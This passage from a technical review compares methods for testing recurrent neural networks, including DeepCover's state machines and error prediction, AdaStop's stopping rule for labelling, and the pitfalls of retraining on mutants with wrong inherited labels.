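One measure of the machine's quality is purity, the share of inputs whose predicted label is the most common one in the cluster containing their last hidden state. On an LSTM for handwritten digits, DeepCover reached 93% purity with 25 states, while DeepStellar's method reached 76% with 655. Replacing DeepStellar's principal component analysis with a reduction that uses the predicted labels raised its purity to 90%, so clustering may account for only a small part of DeepCover's advantage. The comparison on a GRU is lopsided because DeepStellar's grid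 had only seven occupied cells for ten digits.

DeepCover's coverage measures had mixed results. Of 11 measures tested, including five of DeepStellar's, only five showed, in all ten combinations of task, network and state machine, a significant difference between accuracy in the areas they target and overall accuracy. Two of those five were DeepStellar's transition measures. The test doesn't require accuracy to be lower in the targeted areas, so a measure could pass even if it leads testers towards easy inputs.

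To predict errors, DeepCover trains a decision tree on six features of an input's path through the machine. The most important feature compares the predicted label with the labels of training inputs that ended in the same cluster. If 95% of those inputs were labelled 4 and the predicted label for the new input is 9, the prediction is suspicious.

| Task | Network | Area under the curve, DeepStellar's states | DeepCover's states |
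|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Plain recurrent | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Digits | LSTM | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Digits | GRU | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Spoken commands | LSTM | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Spoken commands | GRU | 0.87 | 0.93 |

These rankings are good, and a tester could use them to decide what to label first. But the tree has to learn from labelled errors, which the tester may not have yet. Here the errors came from a test suite generated with transformations such as rotation and added noise. If some of those transformations changed inputs so much that their original labels no longer applied, the tree may partly have learned to recognise such inputs. DeepCover was also not compared with the network's own confidence, which might identify many of the same errors without extra work.

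The two features that describe the final cluster account for 91% of the tree's measured importance. New transitions account for 5%, and the probability of the whole path for less than 1%. This counts against the idea that the step-by-step path reveals errors, though a feature can have low measured importance in a tree because it overlaps with another.

The path probably does contain useful information, and *PAFL* offers some evidence for this. It also builds an automaton from a recurrent network, and scores inputs by how suspicious the short runs within their paths are. The scores identified faulty parts of the network only when the runs were longer than one element. On eight datasets and three kinds of recurrent network, PAFL beat existing fault-localisation methods in 66.74% of the settings. It is unclear, however, how much the path adds once the final state is known.

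### When to stop labelling

A ranking does not tell a tester how far down the list to go. *AdaStop* (2026) treats this as a question of cost. If a label costs c and finding a fault is worth v, labelling is worthwhile while the share of faults among new labels exceeds

τ = c / v

If a label costs 10 cents and finding a fault is worth $2, the threshold is a fault rate of 5%. AdaStop estimates the current fault rate from a sliding window of recent labels. On image classifiers, it found 65% to 84% of the faults while saving 70% to 91% of the labelling budget.

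Stopping after 50 consecutive inputs without a fault gave the best net value, but this rule can end the search too early. If 5% of the remaining inputs produce faults and the inputs are in random order, the next 50 will produce no faults about 8% of the time.

For mutants, v should also fall as labelling proceeds. The first rotated 7 that the network misclassifies may be valuable, but the two-hundredth adds almost nothing. A rule that counts every failure equally would keep selecting near-duplicates.

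*Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020) examined the same trade-off at a company developing autonomous driving. Its method measures how unusual the network's internal response to each image is, and uses this to decide whether the image is worth labelling manually. With generated tests, an unusual response may only mean that the mutant is unreadable, as with DeepStellar's detector.

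### What an improvement after retraining means

*Robust Active Learning* (2021) distinguishes two goals of retraining, better performance on clean inputs and greater robustness. Improving one can worsen the other. For example, the S4 network that Qi and colleagues trained on adversarial digits withstood the attack used in training but did badly on clean digits, so an evaluation should include both clean and adversarial inputs.

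Each seed has hundreds of mutants, so splitting them at random between training and evaluation data puts near-copies of the same image in both sets, and the network can improve by memorising the seeds. All the mutants of one seed should therefore go in the same set. RNN-Test's language model may have benefited from a similar overlap.

*DeepGD* (2023), which presents a selection method for deep networks in general, measures the improvement from retraining on 300 selected inputs as a share of the improvement from retraining on the whole available set. In one comparison the share was 38.03%. At that rate, if the whole set would raise accuracy from 90% to 95%, the 300 inputs would raise it to 91.9%. This is a useful gain for a small amount of labelling, though it leaves out most of the possible improvement.

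DeepVec's results are harder to interpret. Retraining on 15% of the data improved accuracy by 0.29 to 24.01 percentage points more than competing methods did. Where the gap was 24 points, the competitor's network cannot have been more than 76% accurate. That network was either weak or tested on difficult inputs, so the upper figure is a poor guide to how much retraining would help a digit classifier that is already 98% accurate.

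A convincing evaluation of robustness gains from DeepState, or any other selection tool, would test the retrained network on ordinary unseen inputs and on mutants from a different generator. It would also compare that network with one retrained on the same number of randomly chosen inputs, to separate the benefit of selection from the benefit of more data.

### When the added labels are wrong

Selecting mutants for retraining can increase the proportion with wrong inherited labels. In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 mutants no longer showed the seed's digit. A random sample of 400 would contain about eight such mutants, but if the tester retrains on the roughly 400 recorded failures, about half the labels are wrong. Methods that favour inputs with uncertain predictions may have the same effect, since a digit halfway between 6 and 9 is hard to classify and probably no longer matches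 its inherited label.

The effect on training is easy to calculate for inputs the network cannot tell apart. Suppose the training data contain n₉ real 9s, and the tester adds n₆ rotated 6s that look just like them but still have the label 6. If p is the probability the network gives to 9, the usual training loss is

L(p) = −n₉ ln p − n₆ ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = n₉ / (n₉ + n₆). With 300 real 9s and 100 wrong labels, the best value of p falls from 1 to 0.75. With 400 wrong labels it falls to 0.43, and the network learns to call real 9s 6. In practice it may find small differences between the two groups, which would limit the damage. In text, the equivalent is adding "I do like the movie" with the label "negative".

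Evaluating with inherited labels can hide this damage. Suppose 400 held-out failures include 200 images that now clearly show another digit. A network that reproduces every inherited label scores 100% despite being wrong about half the images, while one that classifies every image correctly scores 50%.

Most of this problem disappears if people label the selected mutants before retraining. They can add a mutant that has become a clear 9 to the training data as a 9, and discard an unreadable one. Both kinds of mutant still use some of the labelling budget without revealing a defect, so a generator that produces fewer of them saves money.
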